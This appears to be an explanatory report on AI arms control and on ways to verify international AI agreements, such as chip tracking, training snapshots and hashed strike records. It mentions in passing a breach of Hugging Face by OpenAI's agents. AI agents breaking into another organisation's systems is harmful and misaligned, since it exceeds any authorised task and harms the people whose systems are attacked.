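*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) examines limits on the weapons themselves. Scharre and Lamberth studied attempts at arms control from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster bombs. They counted an attempt as a success if it restrained what states did, even without a treaty.

They built on lists of factors by two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, and sorted them into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how horrible a weapon seems to states, weighed against how useful it is to them. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it and tell if others are obeying it, and how many countries have to agree.

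Whether states give up a weapon depends on both how horrible it is and how useful it is. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, but they are so useful that the states that have them have not given them up. Gas gives an army some advantage by forcing enemy soldiers to fight in masks, but most states think this is not worth the suffering or the risk of retaliation.

The study's appendix lists 44 attempts with a verdict on each. Grouping similar verdicts gives these totals:

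| Verdict | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 16 | Weapons in Antarctica, blinding lasers |
| Generally successful, with exceptions | 8 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, chemical weapons |
| Mixed or partial success | 5 | Incendiary weapons, exports of missile technology |
| Worked for a time | 6 | Limits on navies between the world wars, US-Soviet ban on intermediate-range missiles |
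| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, submarine warfare |
| Unknown | 3 | Ancient Indian bans |

Simple bans did better than complicated rules. Three of the 44 attempts regulated how armies could use a weapon instead of banning it; two failed, and the third, on incendiary weapons, had mixed results. Complicated rules can work in peacetime between two countries, as American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles did. They are much harder to keep in war, when breaking them may save a soldier's life or win a battle.

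Whether an agreement was legally binding mattered little. None of the three non-binding agreements failed outright, and in three other cases rivals held back without any explicit agreement. In one of these, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet during the First World War after reports that British and French troops tortured and killed prisoners who carried it. Fear that the enemy would respond in kind restrained states more than the law did. These six cases may make informal restraint look more effective than it is, because unspoken agreements that fail leave little trace.

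The total of 24 successes or near-successes out of 44 is also less encouraging than it looks. The table gives equal weight to the ban on weapons on the moon, where nobody wanted to put any, and the ban on bombing undefended cities, which failed. Some of the successes have since weakened. New START has expired, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the 1997 treaty against landmines because they feared Russia. Scharre and Lamberth themselves describe arms control as "the exception rather than the rule".

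Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all military AI would be as unrealistic as a ban on industrial technology in the late nineteenth century, and that limits on particular uses are more realistic. They say states should define those uses by purpose, because technical details go out of date. In 1899, for example, states banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and in the First World War Germany got around the ban by releasing gas from canisters.

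A rule should also cover something that other states can observe. A drone that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one that a person steers, so a ban on all small armed drones would be easier to enforce than a ban on autonomous ones alone. But the broader ban would cover many more weapons, including some that states value highly.

By these criteria, a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches is one of the easier agreements to reach. The rule is simple, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and most of them probably do not want automatic launch. However, outsiders cannot check whether a state is keeping the promise. Limits on autonomous weapons do worse on almost every criterion, because the weapons are useful, many countries can build them, and there is no agreement on where autonomy begins. The war in Ukraine has made them still more useful, since a drone that can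 steer itself to its target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link.

Scharre and Lamberth expected progress to be slow. The leading military powers of the industrial age met to discuss arms control in seventeen different years between 1874 and 1938, and many of their agreements did not survive the next war.

### Objections and replies

Some critics fear that measures to make military AI safer would help the other side. Imbrie and Kania acknowledged that more reliable AI would let rivals deploy it faster and more effectively. The best precedent is the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American officials hesitated to share these locks with Pakistan because better control over its weapons might encourage Pakistan to keep them ready to launch.

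How serious this is depends on whether a rival's AI is more dangerous when it is unreliable than when it is reliable. An unreliable nuclear warning system is almost certainly more dangerous than a reliable one, because a false alarm could kill millions of people on both sides. The opposite could be true of autonomous fighter aircraft. States could therefore share safety methods for nuclear systems but keep most other methods to themselves.

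The main argument against limits on weapons is that other countries might cheat. Dodge and Hochberg called AI arms control a mistake in July 2026 because they expected China to cheat. Horowitz and Scharre made a milder version of this point in 2021. They thought democracies were more likely to keep their agreements, partly because their bureaucracies check compliance, so a democracy that gave up a weapon could be vulnerable if others cheated.

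Dodge and Hochberg's comparison with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles is weak because the victors of the First World War imposed that treaty on a defeated country. In the agreements that Scharre and Lamberth studied, states complied mostly because they feared that if they stopped, others would too. That fear restrains states only when both sides have something to lose.

The damage from cheating also depends on what the side that complies has given up. If China failed to answer a hotline or sent out a crewless ship without notice, the United States would lose little, but if China secretly trained a far more capable system while American companies held back, it could gain a lasting lead. Dodge and Hochberg's argument is therefore much stronger against a limit on advanced AI than against the measures Horowitz and Scharre proposed.

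A third criticism is that confidence-building measures fail when countries need them most. India and China had several agreements to keep the peace along their border, and their soldiers still fought there in 2020. But the soldiers mostly avoided using firearms, as the agreements required, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced the number of deaths. This is a modest achievement, but similar restraint in other clashes between nuclear powers could matter a great deal.

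### From proposals to practice

Governments began to discuss autonomous weapons at the UN in 2014, before most of these proposals appeared. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2019 the participants agreed on eleven non-binding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The participants decide by consensus, so any country can block a treaty, and Russia and the United States are among those that have opposed a binding ban. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. In September 2026 Austria was still calling for one.

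Campaigners against landmines faced the same obstacle. Only 14 countries supported a ban when the convention's members met in 1995. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the convention, and 122 of them signed a treaty in Ottawa in 1997. By 2022 states had destroyed or removed more than 53 million mines, though the United States, Russia and China had not joined. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate outside the convention, but the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably not join.

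The United States preferred a code of conduct, and in February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty countries have endorsed. They agree to test military AI throughout its life cycle, train the people who use it, and make sure they can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Much of this repeats the principles that the Pentagon adopted for its own AI in 2020. Horowitz was a Pentagon official working on policy for new technologies when the declaration was launched, so the idea passed fairly directly from scholarship to government.

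China and Russia have not endorsed the Declaration, and nothing in it lets one country check whether another is complying. Horowitz and Scharre had written in 2021 that a statement by like-minded countries would still have some value if the major powers could not agree. The Declaration may improve how its signatories test their weapons, but it does little about the American and Chinese vessels in the example. The first version included a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the United States removed the promise before the final version that November.

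That promise returned in a different form a year later, in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Scharre had listed a similar measure and pointed out that cheating on it would do others little harm, since states would probably sign only if they already meant to keep people in charge. For the same reason, the promise probably changed little. It also covers only the final decision, and a president with minutes to respond to an AI system's warning may be in control only formally.

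Broader talks have been harder to sustain. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the talks stalled. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes this to mismatched delegations, with political officials on one side and technical experts on the other. It recommends that new talks be a modest exchange of technical practice on shared risks, without negotiations over export controls. Politics can also interrupt talks that are going well. According to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, China suspended several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022.

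On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue, according to Axios. The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November. The Hugging Face breach shows why they might want such a channel. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing would have had to work out whether the American government had ordered the attack, and a quick, believable answer from Washington could have prevented retaliation.

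*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* had earlier proposed placing the channel in civilian agencies, because governments tend to cut military contacts first in a crisis. The channel would have been voluntary and limited to shared risks such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and loss of control over AI systems. The two governments would have used other channels for clearly hostile acts by either state.

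This would protect the channel from political disputes, but the channel would be hard to use when a crewless boat encounters a destroyer. The Chinese captain cannot know at first whether the boat has malfunctioned or attacked, and so cannot know which channel to use. Officers at sea would also need an answer within minutes, and a civilian agency may be too slow to give one. The agreements of 1998 and 2014 already cover encounters between the two countries' forces, so rules for crewless ships and aircraft could be added to them without waiting for a wider agreement on AI.

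## Checking compliance: how verification of AI agreements was first worked out

A Chinese officer can see whether an American crewless boat keeps its distance, but not what software steers it or how much computing power was used to train that software. Most limits on advanced AI would concern software and training, so before signing, a government would want to know how it could tell whether its rival was complying.

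Nuclear inspectors weigh plutonium and count missiles. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out, these are physical measurements that any trained expert can check. Nobody has a comparable test that shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Some researchers try to work out what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

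A thorough inspection could also reveal too much. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who describe a trade-off in arms control generally. A state has to reveal enough to reassure its rival, but what it reveals may help the rival win a war or an arms race. The problem is worse with AI, because an inspector who copied a model's files would have the model. Most work on verifying AI agreements has therefore been a search for evidence that shows whether a state kept a rule but reveals very little else.

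### Sealed records of weapon strikes

An early attempt to work out verification came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want limits on military robots. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) considered a treaty that would ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves but allow remotely controlled ones. Compliance with such a treaty is harder to check than compliance with a ban on all armed drones, because a software update might be enough to make a remotely controlled drone autonomous.

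Gubrud and Altmann thought it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software contained no hidden autonomous option. They proposed to prove something narrower after each attack, that a person had ordered it. Their method uses a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. The system would work like this:

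1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands it received, and video of the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and the commander identify themselves with physical keys.
2. A device on the console calculates a hash of this record and stores it with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann called the device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its design would be public.
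3. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes at regular visits. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. If there is good reason to suspect that a machine attacked on its own, the organisation asks the state for that one record and checks it against the hash.

Suppose a drone fired at 14:03:10 and its glass box holds a hash that the console issued at 14:03:07. The command came before the shot, and from a registered console. If the state later edits the record to add an operator who was not there, the hash will no longer match. If there is no hash, the state would have to explain why. A spy who stole the organisation's whole database would learn nothing about tactics or weapons.

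The human operator is the weak point in verification. Gubrud and Altmann admitted that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and an operator who approved every target the computer suggested would leave a record that showed full compliance. They wanted the treaty to require commanders to judge each target without relying on the machine's assessment, but a hash cannot show whether commanders did so.

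The records also help only after an attack. Gubrud and Altmann argued in a follow-up, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, that the risk of exposure should be enough to deter cheating, especially if inspectors also visited the places where states develop and store such weapons. That is plausible in peacetime, but a government that fears losing a war may not care much about a later inquiry. In *ICRAC Working Paper Series launched*, Sauer (2013) described the technical part of the 2013 paper as a "first conceptual sketch".

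### Making developers' claims checkable

In 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and more than fifty co-authors turned from weapons to companies in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. AI companies were publishing ethical principles, and outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. Brundage and his co-authors sorted ways of making such claims checkable into three groups:

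- Institutional mechanisms change who does the checking and what reasons people have to be honest. One example is an outside auditor who sees confidential material but publishes only a verdict, as a financial auditor does.
- Software mechanisms make AI systems easier to examine. One example is an audit trail, a log of how developers built and tested a system and what it did in use. Investigators could use it to trace a failure, much as they use an aircraft's flight recorder.
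- Hardware mechanisms concern the chips. One example is precise measurement of the computing power that a project used, so that outsiders can compare a company's account with the chips it had.

These mechanisms mostly help honest developers prove that they are honest. A treaty also has to catch undeclared projects, which have no auditor and share no audit trail. But these projects still need chips, electricity and a building, which is why later work on verification focused on hardware.

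### Inspecting part of a machine

In *AI Verification*, a report for CSET, Mittelsteadt (2021) asked how inspectors could tell whether a machine such as a military drone contains AI, and which of its functions the AI could control. Many experts had assumed that inspectors would need to read all of the drone's software, because any unread part might contain AI. States would never agree to that, and even if they did, machine learning produces software that the best engineers cannot decipher.

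Mittelsteadt pointed out that a machine is a collection of subsystems. Apple would be much more willing to show an inspector the iPhone's flashlight code than its operating system code. Similarly, a drone's owner could open only the subsystems that the treaty covers, which Mittelsteadt called verification zones. Inspectors would assume that every closed subsystem contains AI.

Inspectors would then check where the weapons subsystem gets its instructions. If the instructions can come only from a human operator, through parts the inspectors have seen, no AI elsewhere in the drone can fire the weapon. If they can come from a part closed to inspection, the inspectors cannot clear the drone. A small checkpoint program could let a closed navigation system pass on coordinates but block any order to fire, so inspectors would only have to understand the checkpoint.

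An inspection shows only what the drone was like that day, so Mittelsteadt added ways to notice later changes.

| Mechanism | What it tells inspectors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verification zones | Whether AI could send commands to a chosen subsystem | Engineers would have to redesign many existing machines |
| Looking for AI chips | Whether a subsystem has processors made for AI | Ordinary processors can run AI too, and may be enough for a small drone |
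| Hashes of the software | Whether the code has changed since the last visit | A harmless update also changes the hash |
| Scrambled code that still runs | The same, from a copy that inspectors can keep but not understand | Experts could undo the best methods of the time in about a day |
| A sensor for electromagnetic radiation | Whether the electronics behave as they did when inspectors approved them | Ageing parts and nearby equipment can change the readings |

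The radiation sensor has some basis in existing research. Computers give off faint radiation as they work, and the pattern depends on the code they are running. Researchers funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, used these patterns to detect malicious software more than 99% of the time. Nobody had tried the method on treaty compliance, and software that keeps learning might change its own pattern.

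Mittelsteadt did not expect any of this to defeat a determined cheat. He took his standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought verification was good enough if it revealed a militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, verification zones look useful for a small fleet of expensive aircraft that take years to modify, but weak against a software update that reaches thousands of cheap drones on the first day of a war.

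The redesign would also be slow. Mittelsteadt compared it to chemical disarmament. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, and in 2021 the United States was still aiming to finish destroying its stocks by 2023.

### Why chips became the thing to count

AI developers need algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hard to trace, but compute depends on chips, which are physical objects. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) counted fewer than two dozen plants in the world with the technology to make them. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Shulman and Armstrong had expected that inspectors would have to watch scientists and computers everywhere, but by 2023 inspectors could look for the large numbers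 of chips that the most advanced work required.

Counting chips is not enough, because a data centre looks the same whether it is training a medical model or a cyberweapon. The IAEA has a similar difficulty, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material. Governments that cannot tell harmless uses from dangerous ones may stop selling the equipment. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, partly out of concern that the chips would help to build weapons or violate human rights. Shavit suggested that the United States might be able to relax such restrictions if the two governments could agree on permitted uses and China could prove that its companies kept to them.

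### Shavit's scheme step by step

Suppose a treaty bans training a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (usually called FLOP) unless a safety body has approved the project. Shavit's scheme would check compliance in five steps.

1. Governments monitor the chip factories and follow each chip to its buyer. A directory records who owns every chip, by serial number.
2. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. At random moments, software built into the chip saves a copy of that part, called a snapshot, and calculates a hash of it. The owner keeps the copy, and the hash is what inspectors will look for.
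3. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, which contains the data in the order the model saw them, the settings, and earlier versions of the model. At first it gives the inspectors only hashes of the transcript.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. They confirm that the owner still has them, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. They can do this at the data centre or have the chips brought to a neutral site.
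5. The developer shows that the declared training explains each snapshot. Inspectors have short stretches of the training repeated and check that the results match.

The last step works because training on the same data, in the same order, with the same settings and starting point, leads to almost the same weights. A snapshot contains so many numbers that a different training run would practically never produce it by chance. A developer who secretly trained a banned model should therefore find it hard to pass off the snapshot as the result of harmless work. Once the inspectors trust the transcript, they can find out how much compute the developer used, whether the data included examples of cyberattacks, and how well the finished model does on a test of dangerous skills.

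Developers would not want inspectors to read their transcripts, which contain their most valuable secrets. Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer would load the transcript there, the cluster would run the checks, and the inspectors would learn only the results. A developer that refused to take part would look guilty, as in a financial audit.

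### How many chips inspectors have to check

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips were used to train a banned model, each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of not being one of them. The chance that none of 300 chips was used is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so checking 300 chips has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was.

A chip used for the banned training is useful to inspectors only if it stored a snapshot. If chips store one every ten days on average, a chip that spent 30 days on that training has a 95% chance of holding at least one. Allowing for chips without one lowers the inspectors' chance of success only slightly, to about 94%.

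The required sample of 300 chips depends on the share of chips used in the violation and hardly at all on the total, so it is about the same for 10,000 chips as for 10 million. But a given training run needs a fixed amount of computing, so its share shrinks as the world builds more chips. A run on 1,000 chips uses 1% of a stock of 100,000 but only 0.01% of a stock of 10 million. With the larger stock, inspectors would have to check about 30,000 chips for the same 95% chance of finding one used in the run.

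Large training runs are much easier to catch than small ones. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to check each year to have a 90% chance of finding a banned run within 30 days of its end, assuming all the chips were Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of the time.

| Training run | Operations | Checks a year if an owner has 100,000 chips | Checks a year for 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
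| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected larger model | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected much larger model | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

He also estimated how many inspectors would be needed. With 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100, finding a training run of about 10²⁵ operations would require some 232,000 chip checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that is 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

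That estimate is encouraging, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. If the world's computing power grew tenfold and the limit stayed at 10²⁵, the job would need about 2,300 inspectors. The figures also assume that the banned run reaches at least twice the limit, because only snapshots taken after the run passes the limit count as evidence.

Timing is a more serious problem. Inspectors who find a banned training run a month after it finished may be too late, as Shulman and Armstrong had feared. Shavit proposed setting the inspectors' threshold at a fraction of the real limit and checking chips continuously, so that inspectors would catch a run while it was still growing. The drawback is that halving the threshold roughly doubles the number of checks.

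### Baker's lessons from nuclear inspections

A verification scheme can be technically sound and still be unacceptable to every government. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI, looked for evidence on this by comparing three kinds of past nuclear agreement.

| Agreements | How states check them | Record |
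|---|---|---|
| Against the spread of nuclear weapons | Accounts of nuclear material, inspections and, since the 1990s, more access to undeclared sites | The older system missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The stronger one has no known major failure |
| American and Russian limits on weapons | Satellites at first, later also inspectors who count missiles | One accusation of serious secret cheating under the strongest treaties, which the United States made after detecting a Russian missile |
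| Bans on nuclear tests | Sensors around the world that pick up sound waves, tremors and particles | The international network detected all six known North Korean tests |

The strongest system of each kind has no known major failure. But few states have tried to cheat these systems, so the record is better evidence of deterrence than of how well inspectors would do against a determined opponent. Baker also noted that successful cheating might never become public.

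He thought the record justified "qualified optimism" about treaties on very large training runs, and used it to answer three likely objections. The first is secrecy. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based, which is at least as sensitive as the address of a data centre. When American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, the host put a soft cover over the warheads to hide their design. Shavit's trusted cluster is meant to serve the same purpose.

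The second is cost. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. When Baker wrote, estimates of the number of large data centres worldwide ranged from 100 to 1,000, and fewer would have the newest AI chips. Even if inspectors had to cover 1,000 data centres, 2,900 inspections would allow almost three visits to each every year.

The third objection is that governments have never agreed to anything like this for AI. Baker replied that nuclear inspections, such as the IAEA's, had started weak and grown stronger. The superpowers let inspectors count intermediate-range missiles before the more important long-range ones. He therefore advised states to set up a limited system early, with rules that are easy to strengthen.

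Baker also sketched how inspectors might keep track of AI chips, using methods close to those of nuclear verification. They would monitor factories' purchases, film storage rooms, follow shipments, check serial numbers at random and listen to informants. He counted at least five layers of defence against keeping many chips at secret sites, and three against tampering with chips at known ones.

Layers of verification help because a violator has to get past all of them. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and the layers failed independently, a violation would go undetected 12.5% of the time with three layers and about 3% of the time with five. But the layers might not fail independently, because one government controls the guards, the cameras and the paperwork on its own territory.

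Baker's optimism also depends on preparations that nobody had made, starting with developing a cheap way to inspect a chip without exposing its owner's data. The nuclear record shows that governments can accept inspectors once such methods exist, but not that engineers will find one for AI. Baker added that governments were less likely to accept costly inspections for AI, at least while they gave AI security a low priority.

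### What chip monitoring would miss

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability, so a treaty that limits computing power has to keep lowering its limit. Inspectors then have to find smaller training runs, which takes many more checks.

Splitting a banned training run across many sites does little to evade Shavit's method, which works wherever the chips are, as long as the directory lists them. If several companies each contribute a few chips, perhaps because their government orders them to, inspectors can treat all the chips in the world as one stock. Chips outside the directory are a bigger problem. By 2023 companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that the method requires, and governments might not be able to find all of them. Gaming chips can also do some of the training, but slowly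 and at a much higher cost.

The scheme leaves small projects alone because Shavit thought monitoring people's personal computers would be unacceptable. He accepted that someone could still train a small model for a terrorist's drone, or adapt a large existing model to a harmful purpose. Like Chesterman's agency, the scheme could not stop people from running copies of a dangerous model that already existed.

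Some of the technical steps had no solution either. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no reliable method for a chip to detect whether it was training an AI model. Some chips would have to be exempt until somebody found such a method.

Matching a snapshot to its training was harder still. Computer scientists had developed a similar method, proof of learning, to help people prove that they had trained a model themselves, but others showed that it could accept false evidence. An inspector needs a stronger version, because a government that wants to hide a banned model might spend more on faking the transcript than it spent on the training. One promising safeguard was to make developers commit to their data before training starts. But Shavit saw no obvious way to apply this to some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results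 of its own actions, because the data do not exist before training starts. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning.

Secrecy also complicates the repairs. War on the Rocks describes how solving one verification problem can make another worse. If inspectors get more detailed logs, they may learn how a rival trains its models. If the rival blurs the logs to prevent this, the inspectors become less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty at home can then use that uncertainty to demand still more access. Better analysis by AI helps inspectors find violations, but it also helps them deduce things they were never supposed to know.

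### From designs to a draft treaty

Researchers spent the next three years filling in the gaps. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for more work on tamper-proof chip features that protect privacy, and on how states should respond to violations. Shavit had mostly left the second question open, although detecting a violation achieves little if states have not decided how to respond. The responses would have to be proportionate, so that a small breach did not bring down the treaty.

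*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, discussed two approaches to "verifiable confidential computing", which lets outsiders check a computation without seeing its contents. Companies already have some reason to develop this, because business customers want proof that nobody has looked at their data. The Initiative is cautiously optimistic about verification but does not expect industry alone to reach the level of security that states demand in arms control. Unlike a bank worried about hackers, a government has to worry that a rival's intelligence service tampered with the chip before delivery.

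In 2025 a RAND team that included Baker and Brundage described six largely independent layers of verification for large AI projects. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use separate devices attached to the chips, which would help if one side did not trust the chips' manufacturer. The other three depend on people, for example programmes that protect whistleblowers. This approach is broader than Shavit's. A project with hundreds of staff is hard to keep secret, and an engineer can report it without breaking any encryption. But whistleblowers are less likely to come forward in countries that punish them severely.

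The RAND team warned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or thoroughly tested. Some of the basic parts already exist. Hash functions are reliable enough to secure Bitcoin. Chips can block built-in software that their manufacturer has not approved, and Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its products. By 2023 Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to build into their chips a security component whose published design outsiders can examine.

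Other parts of a verification system have worked only in research, such as repeating sections of a training run or detecting changed software from the radiation the hardware emits. Glass boxes, verification zones, software that logs a model's weights for inspectors, and a trusted cluster shared by rival governments existed only on paper when they were proposed. Nobody had tested a complete system against a state that was trying to beat it.

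The most ambitious plan to use these ideas came from MIRI in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would sort training runs by size:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, the treaty bans them.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and the coalition monitors the training.
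- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

These limits are so strict that they would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using models that already existed. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would need, and because better algorithms would make models trained below the limit more capable each year.

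Random checks would be difficult at this scale, because on Shavit's assumptions, finding a run of 10²⁴ operations among 10 million chips would take about 2.3 million checks a year. Scher and colleagues instead want inspectors to have continuous access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves. Under their proposal, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. By Shavit's figure for an H100's speed, 16 of them running nonstop at full speed would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. The chip rule would therefore do little to enforce the lower limit, but it would make breaking the upper one very slow at any single unmonitored site.

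Intelligence agencies and police, as well as inspectors, would look for the chips by following sales records, checking for unusual electricity use, acting on tips and demanding access to suspicious places. Much of this resembles Baker's plan for keeping track of chips.

The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, including some work on better algorithms. This closes the largest gap in a limit on computing, but inspectors would again have to watch people, which the focus on chips was meant to avoid, because a new algorithm may begin with a few researchers and a modest number of computers. Scher and colleagues rely on legal bans and several kinds of monitoring, and they admit that verification could leak sensitive information.

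They also concede that there is no political will for such an agreement, and that progress in AI could make it less effective. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Verification is supposed to remove the worry that a rival will catch up, but governments have to want an agreement before they will pay for verification or let inspectors in.

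In July 2026 the letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for verification tools of this kind. Some of the groundwork Shavit suggested in 2023 does not need a treaty. Governments could build trusted clusters, which auditors could also use to test companies' models without taking copies. Companies could let inspectors practise in their data centres and publish hashes of their own training transcripts. Publishing hashes would not prove a company had no secret models, but other companies could try to verify the transcripts and test whether the method works.

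## The proposals of 2023 and what they took from earlier work

When Shavit published his plan for monitoring AI chips in March 2023, only a small group of researchers was thinking about how to inspect AI projects. By July, the UN Secretary-General had spoken about AI to the Security Council, and companies, former heads of state and scholars had all called for new international bodies. Many of the proposed bodies resemble proposals from 2009 to 2022. The resemblance does not prove that they drew on the earlier work, since anyone who has heard of the IAEA could propose a similar agency for AI. Reference lists and authors' careers are better evidence of influence.

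### From ChatGPT to the Security Council

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, date many of the events that followed:

- 16 April 2023: Google's chief executive calls for global AI regulation in a television interview.
- 4 May: The White House holds a meeting with the heads of AI companies.
- 16 May: A US Senate committee holds a hearing on rules for AI.
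- 22 May: OpenAI's leaders call for an international authority. Microsoft publishes its own plan for governing AI three days later.
- 30 May: Dozens of leading AI scientists sign a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- 7 June: Britain announces a global summit on AI safety.
- 18 July: António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, addresses the Security Council on AI.

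Trager and colleagues thought that even the people calling for international governance had only "nascent ideas" about what would work.

### An agency and an authority

Gary Marcus, who had wanted a CERN for AI in 2017, and Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, proposed an International Agency for AI in The Economist on 18 April 2023. According to *International AI Institutions*, their agency would bring experts together and develop tools to help find technical and political ways of keeping AI safe, secure and peaceful. The review lists it among bodies that build political consensus, and despite its name it has little in common with the IAEA's inspectorate.

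OpenAI's proposal, signed by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an authority much closer to the IAEA. It could inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a system, and set requirements for keeping it secure. It would not regulate projects below a threshold of capability or computing power. The authority would oversee the companies building the most capable systems, including OpenAI itself, whereas the agency Chesterman proposed in 2021 was meant to police a few forbidden uses and features of AI.

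Proposals for other agencies followed within months. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, wanted the UN's International Law Commission to draft a treaty creating an International AI Safety Agency. The campaign group PauseAI proposed an agency with the same name that would approve large training runs. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in responsible AI, wanted AI companies to fund a body that could order them to change a generative AI model or stop using it.

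### Four bodies with different jobs

In July Ho and colleagues divided the work among four bodies and gave reasons to doubt each of them.

- **A Commission on Frontier AI** would assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, as the IPCC does for climate change. Because there was little research to assess, it might also have to hold conferences and publish research agendas. Ho and colleagues thought that smaller, less formal panels might keep up with AI better.
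- **An Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set standards, help states to apply them and perhaps check that they did. The checks could range from states reporting on themselves to inspections of large data centres. Standards take a long time to agree, and states might not join.
- **A Frontier AI Collaborative** would buy or develop advanced AI and share it with countries that companies serve badly. It could also offer access as a reward for joining an agreement. The difficulty is that a system powerful enough to protect countries against dangerous AI would itself be dangerous in the wrong hands.
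- **An AI Safety Project** would give leading researchers the computers and models they need to make AI safer. To avoid draining companies of safety staff, it could let them hold posts in both places.

Governments could give these jobs to existing organisations. Ho and colleagues did not claim that their grouping was the best one, and their paper is closer to a list of options than a plan.

### Certifying countries

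The report by Trager and colleagues, which came out at the end of August, is a plan for one organisation. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries, not companies or AI projects. Its subject is civilian "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety. The scheme would work in four steps:

1. A first group of states founds the IAIO and agrees on minimum standards for regulating AI.
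2. The IAIO checks whether each country has adopted the standards and enforces them. National regulators deal with the companies.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, or whose suppliers used it.
4. Certified countries can also stop selling AI chips and other inputs to uncertified ones.

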